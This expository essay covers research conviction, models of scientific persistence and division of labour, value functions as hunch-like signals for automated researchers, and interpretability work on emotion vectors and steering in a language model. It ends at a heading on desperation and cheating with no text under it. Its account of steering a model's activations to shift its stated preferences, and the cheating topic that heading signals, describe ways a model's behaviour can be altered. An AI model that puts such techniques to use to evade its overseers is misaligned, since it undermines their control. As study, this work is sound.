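Part of the problem was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, against the instructions given to both people and models. With the questions visible, Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same one. When the team hid the question, its score on those 18 pairs rose to 47%.

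The comparison with people also has a weakness, because only the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their ratings, and their agreement was clearly above chance only after discussion. The team replies that these models already reason before they answer, and that a capable model should make better use of extra reasoning time than of a script that makes it imitate two people talking. The team accepts that it would be more exact to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

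The reply has some support, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but most of the other models did not clearly improve. Even if the test was fair to the models, it doesn't show that a researcher working alone would beat them. Before discussion, researchers who were strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points agreed with others 59% of the time on proposals written for different questions. That is close to Fable 5's 60%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

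### Agreement and correctness

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so it is unknown which were best. A model with a perfect score on TASTE would predict these researchers' preferences, including the mistaken ones. Scientists can agree and still be wrong, as when dozens reported seeing Blondlot's N-rays, which do not exist. Kanke's study of AI agents avoided this problem by running the proposed experiments.

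Agreement can be evidence of correctness if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two researchers each have an 80% chance of picking the better proposal, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 68% of the time. Strongly confident researchers agreed at this rate after discussion. Agreement of 53% corresponds to about a 62% chance of picking the better proposal. But researchers in one field read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. They could agree 68% of the time and still pick the worse proposal more than half the time.

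People can also agree because they use the same poor shortcut, a point Forscher and colleagues make about track records. If every reviewer counts an applicant's publications, their scores will match whether or not the count predicts good science.

### Stated confidence and felt conviction

In TASTE, researchers marked their confidence once for each set of three proposals, using a control labelled "topic confidence". A researcher who knew the subject well might have chosen "strong" without feeling strongly about any of the proposals, and another might have loved one proposal but chosen "weak" because it was outside her field. Nobody asked the researchers what they felt, so the results are evidence about reported confidence and can't show whether feelings improve research judgement.

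The experiment did not test conviction in the sense of a lasting belief that keeps someone working on an idea. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and did not have to spend a year on the one they preferred. Conviction formed over years might be better informed than a quick rating because the person has seen more evidence, but it might also be worse because she has invested more in being right.

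The results do suggest that other people's opinions are modestly useful. If a researcher feels sure about a proposal, explaining it to a colleague is an easy way to find out whether she has misread it or missed an earlier paper. If she is still sure afterwards, other researchers are somewhat more likely to share her judgement.

Comparing a researcher's judgement with other people's is less helpful when she believes in an idea because she has seen something they have missed. Katalin Karikó's grant reviewers saw little promise in messenger RNA medicines. If someone had tested her judgement in 1995 by comparing it with theirs, she would have scored badly.

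## When is it rational to persist with an unlikely idea?

Katalin Karikó could have been right to work on messenger RNA medicines even if her grant reviewers were right that the medicines were unlikely to succeed. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires strong evidence, but it can be rational to spend time developing and testing a theory that is only promising enough to justify the effort.

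Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which includes making an idea precise, working out its consequences and testing them, but not believing the idea or even thinking it probable. Physicists pursue some models they know are false, such as the Ising model, a deliberately crude picture of how magnets work. Robert Millikan pursued Einstein's equation while expecting it to fail.

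Some reasons justify pursuing an idea but not accepting it. A method's success in a neighbouring field is weak evidence that it will work in this one, but it may justify a month's trial. Researchers in a field can also pursue two incompatible theories at once, although they can't sensibly accept both. Duerr and Fischer compare the decision to pursue an idea to an investment, in which a researcher weighs what she might learn, and how likely she is to learn it, against the time and resources it would take. Sometimes she will learn a lot whatever the result. Physicists expected the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider to be valuable whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

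Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, doubts that the distinction is enough to justify working on the weaker of two theories. If a scientist wants true beliefs, he argues, she should pursue the theory more likely to be true, because work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. He thinks pursuing the weaker theory begins to look rational only when she is part of a community. But a researcher working alone can also have a reason to try the less promising option, because what she learns may improve her later choices.

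### Two lines of research

Suppose a researcher can work on line A, where half of all projects succeed, or on a new line B. She thinks there is a 40% chance that B is a good line, in which 70% of projects succeed, and a 60% chance that it is a poor one, in which 20% succeed. Her expected success rate on B is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

If she has time for only one project, she should choose A. But suppose she has time for several, and one project on B would reveal its true success rate. Trying B first lowers her expected successes on that project by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If B turns out to be good, she stays with it and gains 0.2 expected successes on every later project. If it turns out to be poor, she goes back to A and loses nothing more. The trial therefore adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 expected successes for each later project. This makes up for the initial loss if she has at least two later projects,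 and with ten she comes out 0.7 successes ahead on average.

She can make this choice even if she correctly believes that B is probably the worse line. She only needs to think that B might be better and that she will have time to use what she learns.

A real project is less informative, because a good line of research can produce a failure and a poor one can produce a success. If her first project on B succeeds, her estimated chance of success on the next one rises from 40% to 55%. If it fails, that chance falls to 30%. Even if she switches lines at the best moments, trying B is worthwhile only if she has time for at least four later projects.

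Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler must divide her plays between exploiting the machine that has paid best so far and exploring the others. In the 1970s John Gittins found a way to solve many such problems by giving each option a single number, now called the Gittins index. The index of line B is the success rate at which a completely predictable line would be as attractive as B, given that the researcher can leave B whenever she likes. She should always work on the line with the highest index.

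Suppose that one trial reveals B's true rate, and that each project matters to her d times as much as the one before it, where d is less than 1. The index λ then satisfies

λ = (1 − d) × 0.4 + d × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × λ).

The right-hand side combines the first project, which has a 40% chance of success, and all the later ones, in which she either stays on B at 70% or leaves for the predictable line at λ. If d is 0.9, the index is about 0.63, which is higher than A's 0.5, so she should start with B. If d is 0.5, the index is about 0.49, so she should choose A. A researcher whose contract ends next year therefore has less reason to explore than one who has just got a permanent job.

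Gittins's solution assumes that working on one line teaches her nothing about the others, that the lines she isn't working on stay as they are, and that she can switch between them without losing time. None of these assumptions holds in research. A rival may finish B while she is working on A, and moving to a new field can take a year. The index is more useful for explaining why an option should be rated more highly for being uncertain than for deciding what to work on next.

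### How many failures are too many?

Trying an unlikely idea once is easier to justify than continuing after it has failed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an idea is workable. If it is, she has a 20% chance of success in each year she works on it, and if it isn't, she has none. Success would be worth 20 ordinary successes. She could instead spend each year on an ordinary project with a 50% chance of success.

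In the first year, the idea is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2 ordinary successes on average, more than twice the 0.5 she could expect from an ordinary project. Each failed year lowers the chance that the idea is workable. After four failed years the chance is about 15%, and another year is worth about 0.6. After five it is about 12%, and another year is worth slightly less than 0.5. She should therefore work on the idea for up to five years and then stop, even though she has only about a 20% chance of succeeding in that time.

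The five-year limit applies only if every result so far has been a failure. A partial result, such as cells making the intended protein, could raise the chance that the idea is workable and justify more time. In practice, much of the skill is recognising which results count as progress.

### Dividing the work in a field

A scientific field can try several ideas at once, so it may benefit when some members work on ideas that most of them think are inferior. In Kitcher's model, a group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n chemists use a method, their chance of success is

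p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly extra workers help. Each additional chemist adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the methods will work, so the field's total chance of success is the sum for the two methods.

For example, suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and k is 0.2 for both.

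| How the chemists choose | On method I | On method II | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| The field divides them as well as possible | 12 | 8 | 79% |

The prize-seekers spread out because a chemist who joins a crowded method competes with more people for the same prize. They do much better as a field than chemists who consider only which method is better, though none of them is trying to help the field. They also don't need conviction, because a chemist can move to method II while still thinking it will probably fail.

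Kitcher shows that this arrangement can break down. If a method needs many workers before it has much chance of success, nobody gains by being the first to switch to it, and a large field can get stuck on another method. A laboratory head who moves a whole team at once could solve the problem. Kitcher also suggests that perseverance and personal investment may help keep people working on a neglected idea, and that a field can benefit from a "stubborn minority" even when its members are unreasonable.

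His prize-seekers need to know roughly how many people are using each method and how likely it is to succeed. According to the University of Pennsylvania project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two of the main assumptions in models of this kind produced qualitatively different behaviour. The models therefore can't establish that competition for prizes divides scientists well.

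### Stubborn scientists in simulations

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects in advance, but real scientists have to discover them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of this process in 2010, which later researchers have tested and extended. Simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods. In the usual version, the better one works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the scientists she is in contact with.

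Nobody tests a method she thinks is worse, so if the better method has an unlucky run early on, everyone may abandon it and never collect the evidence that could change their minds. Zollman compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the theory, later shown to be correct, that bacteria cause ulcers.

Zollman found that stubbornness can prevent this mistake. A scientist who starts as if she has seen a method succeed twice and fail twice will lower her estimate of its success rate from 50% to 29% after three more failures. If she starts as if she has seen 500 of each, three failures make almost no difference. A community of stubborn scientists is more likely to settle on the better method when all results are shared. But when each scientist sees the results of only a few others, stubbornness can keep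 them disagreeing even after 10,000 rounds.

The simulation assigns the starting beliefs at random, so a stubborn scientist is no more likely to be right than anyone else. Her stubbornness helps because she keeps testing the method that the others have given up. Strong convictions can therefore help a field even if they carry no information about which ideas are good.

In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2022) extended the model to include confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Their simulated scientists always accept their own results but may ignore other people's. A scientist accepts someone else's result with probability λ^t, where λ is how probable she thought the result was and t is the strength of her bias. When t is 0, she has no bias and accepts every result. If she thought a result had a 5% chance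 of occurring, she accepts it 22% of the time when t is 0.5 and 5% of the time when t is 1.

In this version, more bias made the community more likely to agree on the better method, though agreement took longer. Gabriel and O'Connor then tried a harsher rule, under which scientists discarded every result that seemed less likely than a fixed threshold. Communities often split into camps that could no longer influence each other. When the threshold was high, fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs.

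Gabriel and O'Connor call the first kind of bias moderate, but it can still lead a scientist to reject most of what she hears. Unlike the second kind, though, it gives every result some chance of being accepted. A researcher who is hard to persuade may therefore be useful to her field, but probably not if she has decided in advance to dismiss all contrary evidence.

Confirmation bias also does harm in two models built on other assumptions. In *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020), bias above a certain strength isolates some people and prevents agreement. In Fernandes's *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), people interpret ambiguous public signals and never reach fully accurate opinions.

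### Do these results apply to real science?

The benefits occur mainly when the problem is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) re-examined Zollman's related finding that communities can do better when their members share fewer results. In the original problem, one method worked 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. With six scientists, the advantage of sharing less disappeared once the better method worked at least 53% of the time. When 100 scientists worked on the original problem and shared everything, they reached the right answer 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. When each shared results with only two others, they were right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

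That test concerned communication, but Gabriel and O'Connor report the same limit for confirmation bias, which does little good on easy problems and always delays agreement. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed several of Zollman's assumptions, including how scientists judge which theory to work on, and found that results varied strikingly with the conditions. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues against drawing conclusions about actual science from such simulations until researchers have tested how much the results depend on the assumptions.

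Rosenstock and colleagues do regard as robust the result that a community does better on hard problems if its members disagree for a while before settling on an answer. The models give much less support to any particular way of keeping the disagreement going, including stubbornness.

### Is conviction necessary?

A field can keep testing an unpopular idea even if no one has conviction about it. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists usually choose the method that looks best but sometimes deliberately try the other. When they explored often enough, communities that shared all their results did better than those that shared few. Gabriel and O'Connor cite an argument by Jingyi Wu and O'Connor that funding agencies are a better source of variety than stubborn scientists, because an agency can pay some people to test less popular ideas while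 everyone can learn from all the evidence.

A single person can keep rival ideas in mind without favouring any of them. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists who tracked how well the evidence supported each of two theories of burning. In one theory, a burning substance releases phlogiston, and in the other, it takes up oxygen. When the evidence changed, the simulated scientists became uncertain and then switched theories. However, they were given evidence and didn't have to choose experiments, so the simulation doesn't test whether someone this open-minded would keep working on the less likely theory.

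The best argument for conviction is that it helps people persist. A simulated scientist follows the rule "try B 10% of the time" without effort. A person who has calculated a 20% chance of success may not be able to spend five years on the idea, persuade students to join her and apply again after each rejected grant. Believing that the idea will work could make this bearable. The argument is plausible, but none of these models tests it, because their scientists never get discouraged. Millikan's case also shows that the belief doesn't have to be about the answer. Curiosity, ambition or a secure salary might also be enough to keep someone going.

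Conviction also has a disadvantage for the person who holds it. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that their biased scientists ignore evidence that would, on average, improve their decisions in the meantime. In the example of the 20 chemists, the five who work on method II have only a 19% chance of success between them. Their work is useful to the field, but if they each become convinced that method II will succeed, they are badly wrong about the odds and may mislead students who are deciding whether to join them. A researcher can avoid this by working as hard as a believer would while giving her honest estimate to anyone who asks.

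### Escalation of commitment

People often persist for reasons that have nothing to do with the idea's prospects. According to GLOBIS Insights, the management scholar Barry Staw introduced the term "escalation of commitment" in 1976 for the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In his experiment, business students playing an executive gave research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how it performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else.

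Giving more money to a struggling division can be reasonable, since the division may need it most. But both groups had the same information about the company, so the difference suggests that the first group was partly defending its own decision.

In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete and had used most of a $10 million budget when a competitor launched a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish it. Another 60 people read a version in which the company had not yet started the plane, and only 10 of them would have spent $1 million on it. *The psychology of project termination* lists this sunk cost effect among the three most studied causes of escalation, together with self-justification and the wish to complete a project.

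These imaginary business decisions show that people can feel more committed to a project without having learned anything good about it, though they don't show how often scientists persist too long. A researcher who has worked on an idea for four years has more to justify and more to lose by stopping, so her conviction may grow even as the evidence for the idea gets worse.

In the five-year example, the researcher should lower her estimate that the idea is workable from 30% to about 12% by the end of the fifth year. If conviction keeps it at 30%, each new year will still seem to be worth 1.2 ordinary successes, and she will never see a reason to stop.

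Past work can justify continuing if it makes the remaining work cheaper or more likely to succeed. A researcher five years into a project can check this by imagining that someone else did the work so far and has offered her the equipment and results. If she wouldn't take over the project, she probably shouldn't continue it. It is hard to judge one's own work impartially, so she could put the question to a colleague who had no part in starting the project. Before starting a project, she could also write down which results would justify a sixth year.

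## Would an automated researcher need something that works like a hunch?

An automated researcher, like a human one, has far more possible experiments than it has time to run, and it finds out late which were worth running. Suppose a project has six steps with ten sensible options at each, which makes a million possible projects. If the agent can quickly narrow each choice to the three most promising options, only 729 remain. The argument for hunches in AI is that an agent needs a quick, early signal to narrow its choices like this, and that feelings provide one in people.

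Speed isn't enough, though. If only one path leads to a discovery, and the agent has an 80% chance of keeping the right option at each step, there is only about a 26% chance that the right path is among the 729.

### Emotion as an interruption

Herbert Simon, who described intuition as recognition, made an early version of the argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was responding to the complaint that computer models of thinking left out emotion and pursued one goal at a time. He pictured the mind as a processor that works through a hierarchy of goals and can do only a few things at once.

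Such a processor needs rules for ending a task. It can stop when it reaches its goal or finds a result that is good enough. It can also stop when it runs out of time, which Simon called "impatience", or when a set of methods has failed, which he called "discouragement". Despite their names, the last two rules don't require emotion. An automated researcher could abandon a project after 20 days or three failed methods just by counting.

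Simon brought in emotion because some events, such as a loud noise, hunger or an alarming memory, may need attention before the current task ends. The mind therefore needs a process that monitors for such events and can interrupt the task. Simon equated this interrupt system with much of what people call emotional behaviour. He largely ignored the feelings themselves, which he assumed came from the bodily arousal that followed. Later, in the same tradition, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) linked emotions to interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals.

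An automated researcher could also benefit from being interrupted. If it notices while writing up a result that its test questions also appear in the training data, it should stop writing. But Simon was explaining how people think, and his argument is strongest for a mind that can attend to only a few things, whereas a company can run a second program only to watch for trouble.

Too many interruptions are also harmful. Simon noted that an intense, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting a person's response to it, so that they never deal with it properly. Practice reduces the need for interruptions. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk while steering.

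### Deciding what to ignore

Working out which of a million facts matter to the next experiment is much harder than setting an alarm for a known problem, because checking each fact for relevance is the work an automated researcher is trying to avoid. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, after a narrower problem in early AI about how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged.

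In 1987 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions solve the problem of deciding what to consider. According to Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, de Sousa thought that an emotion limits the information a person considers, the inferences they draw and the options they choose among. For example, a lover of beauty walking down a dark alley may want to admire the lamplight on the wet pavement, but when she hears a strange noise, fear turns her attention to the noise and to what she should do about it.

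People can learn such reactions. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, describes a pilot terrified by a red light on the dashboard, although nobody is born afraid of red lights. A researcher who once lost a month's work to leaked test data may feel a similar alarm when a model scores 99%.

De Sousa compared emotions to perception, which can stay the same despite what a person knows. For example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Majeed argues that emotions can direct attention without persisting in this way, but that this persistence prevents a person's other beliefs from overriding them. That helps when the danger is real but harms a person who has a phobia of spiders.

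The designer of an automated researcher would face the same trade-off. An agent that can overrule its own stop signal may find reasons to spend another month on a hopeless project, but one that can't will abandon some good projects even after it has correctly concluded that the signal is wrong.

Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, objects that emotions themselves depend on context. A knife is useful when you are making supper but frightening when someone threatens you with it. Similarly, a sudden improvement in a model's score is good news if the new method caused it and bad news if the test answers leaked. Something must therefore identify the situation before the right feeling can occur, and Ransom thinks this other mechanism identifies it without any help from emotion. Once a person knows the situation, emotions can help them choose, but only as one shortcut among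 several. Ransom concludes that emotions are unlikely to be much use in solving the frame problem for AI.

Progress in AI supports Ransom to some extent. Seager illustrated the difficulty with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that named Queen Elizabeth as president of the United States in 1600. Current models rarely make mistakes like that, and they can find the one relevant paragraph in a long document. Developers did not have to build emotions into these models to achieve this, although training may have produced signals that work like emotions.

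### Value functions

In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel interviewed Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever described a brain-damaged man much like Damasio's patient Elliot. The man felt no emotion and took hours to choose his socks. When Patel asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing". He didn't think there was a great analogy, though, because value functions were not prominent in AI training at the time.

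In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. The value of a state s is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent doesn't know the true values, so it estimates them from experience. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it can check its estimate by calculating the temporal-difference error:

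δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A positive error means that things have gone better than the agent expected, and a negative error means they have gone worse.

Suppose a successful project is worth 100 points, and an agent estimates the value of starting one at 30. After a month it has earned nothing, and its results resemble those of earlier projects that mostly failed, so it estimates the value of its new state at 10. If γ is 0.99 per month, the error is

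δ = 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 30 = −20.1.

The project may have eight months left, but the agent already has a sign that it is going badly. It can compare the new value with its other options, and switch if another project is worth 15 or stay if the best alternative is worth 8. It can also correct its original estimate by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is one tenth, the estimate falls from 30 to about 28, and the agent will value similar projects slightly less in future. Since V includes only future rewards, the month already spent is a sunk cost and doesn't count in favour of continuing.

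Sutskever explained that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem, and it learns nothing until it gets a grade for its solution. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that she has made a mistake before the game ends. With a good value function, a model that spends a thousand steps on an unpromising direction could likewise learn from the mistake as soon as it recognises it.

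People's feelings seem to be related to these quantities, but researchers disagree about how. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) found that how good people felt during learning tasks depended on the reward, the prediction error and what they could have received instead. People preferred options that made them feel better, as well as those that brought more reward. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* defends a rival theory that only the prediction errors matter, which would make a feeling more like δ than V.

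In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded electrical activity in people's brains during social learning. They found separable signals for people's errors in predicting reward and their errors in predicting their own feelings. Emotion may therefore be more than a running estimate of reward. Sutskever later suggested a looser connection, in which emotions built in by evolution adjust the human value function.

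### How much is an early signal worth?

Suppose an automated researcher has 100 possible directions. Each takes 20 days to complete, and five will succeed. Completing them all would take 2,000 days, or 400 days per success.

Now suppose the agent pauses on day 4 of each direction and uses a quick signal to decide whether to continue. The signal keeps 80% of the good directions and 20% of the bad ones. The agent spends 400 days on the first stage, then another 16 days on each of the 23 directions that remain. The table compares this with a signal that keeps half of the directions at random.

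| Check on day 4 | Good directions kept | Bad directions kept | Total days | Days per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Informative | 4 | 19 | 768 | 192 |
| Random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 1,200 | 480 |

The informative signal reduces the time spent per success by more than half, even though 19 of the 23 directions it keeps fail. A hunch can therefore be very useful even if it is usually wrong. The random signal is worse than no signal, because the agent spends the first four days on every direction and then drops half of the good ones. A signal that rejects half of the bad directions has to keep more than about 60% of the good ones to be worth using.

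The informative signal also leads the agent to reject one direction that would have succeeded. This hardly matters if there are plenty of other directions to try, because with the signal the agent could expect about ten successes in 2,000 days. But if there are only these 100, it would have to spend another 1,232 days completing the 77 it rejected to find the one it missed, which would be worthwhile only for a very valuable discovery. The example treats all successes as equal, so it overstates the signal's value if the directions it wrongly rejects tend to be the most original.

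Early bad results can also be misleading. When Patel asked about research taste, Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. Together these give him a "top-down belief" that sustains him when experiments contradict it, which may happen only because of a bug.

Some of this persistence is ordinary probability. Suppose a researcher is 70% sure of an idea. If the idea is wrong, the experiment will certainly fail, but if it is right, the experiment will still fail 30% of the time because of bugs. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right is

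(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 0.41.

At 41%, it may make sense to keep looking for a bug. A second failure, from an independent attempt, lowers the chance to about 17%. An agent with an accurate value function would keep going after the first failure and be more willing to stop after the second, and it wouldn't need a separate sense of conviction to do this.

### Curiosity and learning progress

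Completed discoveries are rare, so an agent in a new field may have few rewards from which to learn a value function. AI researchers have therefore tried giving agents an extra reward for curiosity. The simplest version rewards an agent whenever something surprises it. But random noise is always surprising, so the agent may spend all its time watching television static.

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in an agent's predictions instead. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues later tested a version of this idea, known as learning progress, with a robot dog on a baby's play mat. They gave it no task, but it moved on to more complex activities as it learned.

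The reward is the agent's prediction error before a period of study minus its error afterwards. If an agent's error stays at 2% on a topic it has mastered and at 50% on pure noise, it gets no reward for studying either. If its error on a third topic falls from 40% to 30%, it gets a reward of ten percentage points and has a reason to continue. Human interest similarly tends to fade when something is too familiar or seems impossible to understand.

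Learning progress doesn't measure importance. An agent guided by it could get steadily better at predicting the quirks of one dataset and learn nothing that anyone else wants to know. It could also give up too early on a problem that needs a new approach. Students working on insight problems hardly felt they were getting closer until they had the answer, and an agent's learning progress might similarly stay near zero until just before a breakthrough.

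### Could an AI system manage without an early signal?

Sutskever told Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. He thought the more fundamental problem was that AI models generalised much worse than people. In the example of 100 directions, working without a signal takes about twice as much effort per success. With a million possible projects, a researcher without one may never succeed.

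The brain-damaged patient is weak evidence that AI needs emotions. Critics of the comparison point out that he may have kept some emotion, a caution that also applies to Elliot. Ransom adds that patients with this kind of damage show no deficit in theoretical reasoning (reasoning about what to believe). They might be able to judge whether a result is sound but still be bad at choosing a project, because that is a practical decision.

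An agent could replace the quick signal with explicit reasoning. Suppose it spends two days writing a careful analysis of each of the 100 directions and chooses as well as before. The time per success rises from 192 to 242 days, still far less than if it completed every direction. The analysis would be worthwhile even if it took eight days per direction. A language model can write such an analysis in minutes, so an automated researcher may have much less need than a person to save time on reasoning.

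But an agent also has to decide what to reason about and when to stop. If it made those decisions by explicit reasoning, it would need to decide how to reason about them, and so on without end. At some point it must use a fast process that it doesn't analyse. This is probably the best argument that an automated researcher needs something like a hunch. The argument applies most clearly to small choices, such as which thought to follow next, and doesn't show that the agent needs a strong feeling about which project to spend a year on.

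An agent could also try every direction instead of choosing among them. With 100 copies working in parallel, a company could complete 100 directions in 20 days. This would use 2,000 days of computing, compared with 768 if the copies checked their progress on day 4, so that early signal would save money even if it didn't save time. Copies may also duplicate one another's work. Sutskever expected diminishing returns from literal copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently.

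Even if a value function would help, someone has to train it. Patel noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggested in a paper that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished solution is. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. For long projects, though, the difficulty is partly a shortage of examples. A program can play millions of games of Go, each with a clear winner, but it can't complete millions of year-long research projects, and human experts disagree about which of the finished ones were valuable.

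Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition also apply to machines. To choose research programmes, an agent might have to rely on a signal it learned from shorter projects. Sutskever's example of hunger shows how such a signal can mislead. Hunger evolved when food was scarce, and it guides people badly when food is plentiful.

### Does the signal have to be felt?

The arguments of Simon, de Sousa and Sutskever are all about what emotions do, so at most they support the functional reading of "depends on".

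In *Valence series 1 introduction*, the neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain selects thoughts using a signal that is distinct from pleasant or unpleasant feelings. This signal, which he calls "valence", makes the brain keep a thought or discard it and look for another. Someone working on an equation might think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and try something else. The signal is negative in this case, even though the thought isn't particularly unpleasant. The signal can also be positive when the action is unpleasant, as when someone who is cold gets up to fetch a sweater.

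Byrnes describes valence as a mixture of a value function and a reward function. His theory is a hypothesis about the brain, but it could easily be made true by definition. He says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. Neuroscientists could test the useful part of the theory, which is the claim that one particular brain signal determines whether people do what they think of doing.

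Machines already do a version of what a hunch does. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, so it could drop a poor line of play without following it to the end of the game. It had no body, and few people would say that it felt anything. This shows that a machine can have a useful early signal without bodily feedback, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

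Developers could test whether an automated researcher needs such a signal by running the same agent on the same budget with and without it. They would also need a third version with a random signal, to check that any benefit came from the signal's accuracy and not just from the agent stopping more often. If the agent did equally well without the signal, they would have to check whether it had learned another one during training.

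## Do language models already have signals that work like feelings?

Training may already have produced a hunch-like signal in language models, so developers may not need to build one into an automated researcher. Researchers have found two candidates inside these models. Some patterns of activity correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm, and others correspond to confidence in the current approach. Altering either kind can change what a model does next, including how long it keeps trying. It is much less clear whether either would help a model choose good research.

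### Emotion vectors

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, for patterns that correspond to emotions.

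The team chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for "desperate" is the average for the desperate stories minus the average for all the emotions. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 3 and 1 on the desperate stories and 1 and 1 across all the emotions. The desperate vector would be (2, 0), and a high first number would suggest desperation. The team also removed patterns that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text.

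The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, the team changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also differ from one another mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as human emotions do. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show the same thing.

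To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. The new activations are

h′ = h + s × n × v,

where h is the original list, v is the emotion vector with its length set to 1, n is the average length of the model's activations and s is the strength of the steering. A negative s subtracts the emotion. Because the text stays the same, steering tests the causal reading of "depends on".

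### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the vectors activated on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These correlations don't show that the vectors influence preference. Anthropic trains its models not to help with fraud, so fraud would score badly anyway, and a description of fraud might activate the "hostile" vector whatever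 the model preferred.

The steering experiment is better evidence. The team steered the model only on the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to change it more (r = 0.85).

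### Desperation, calm and cheating

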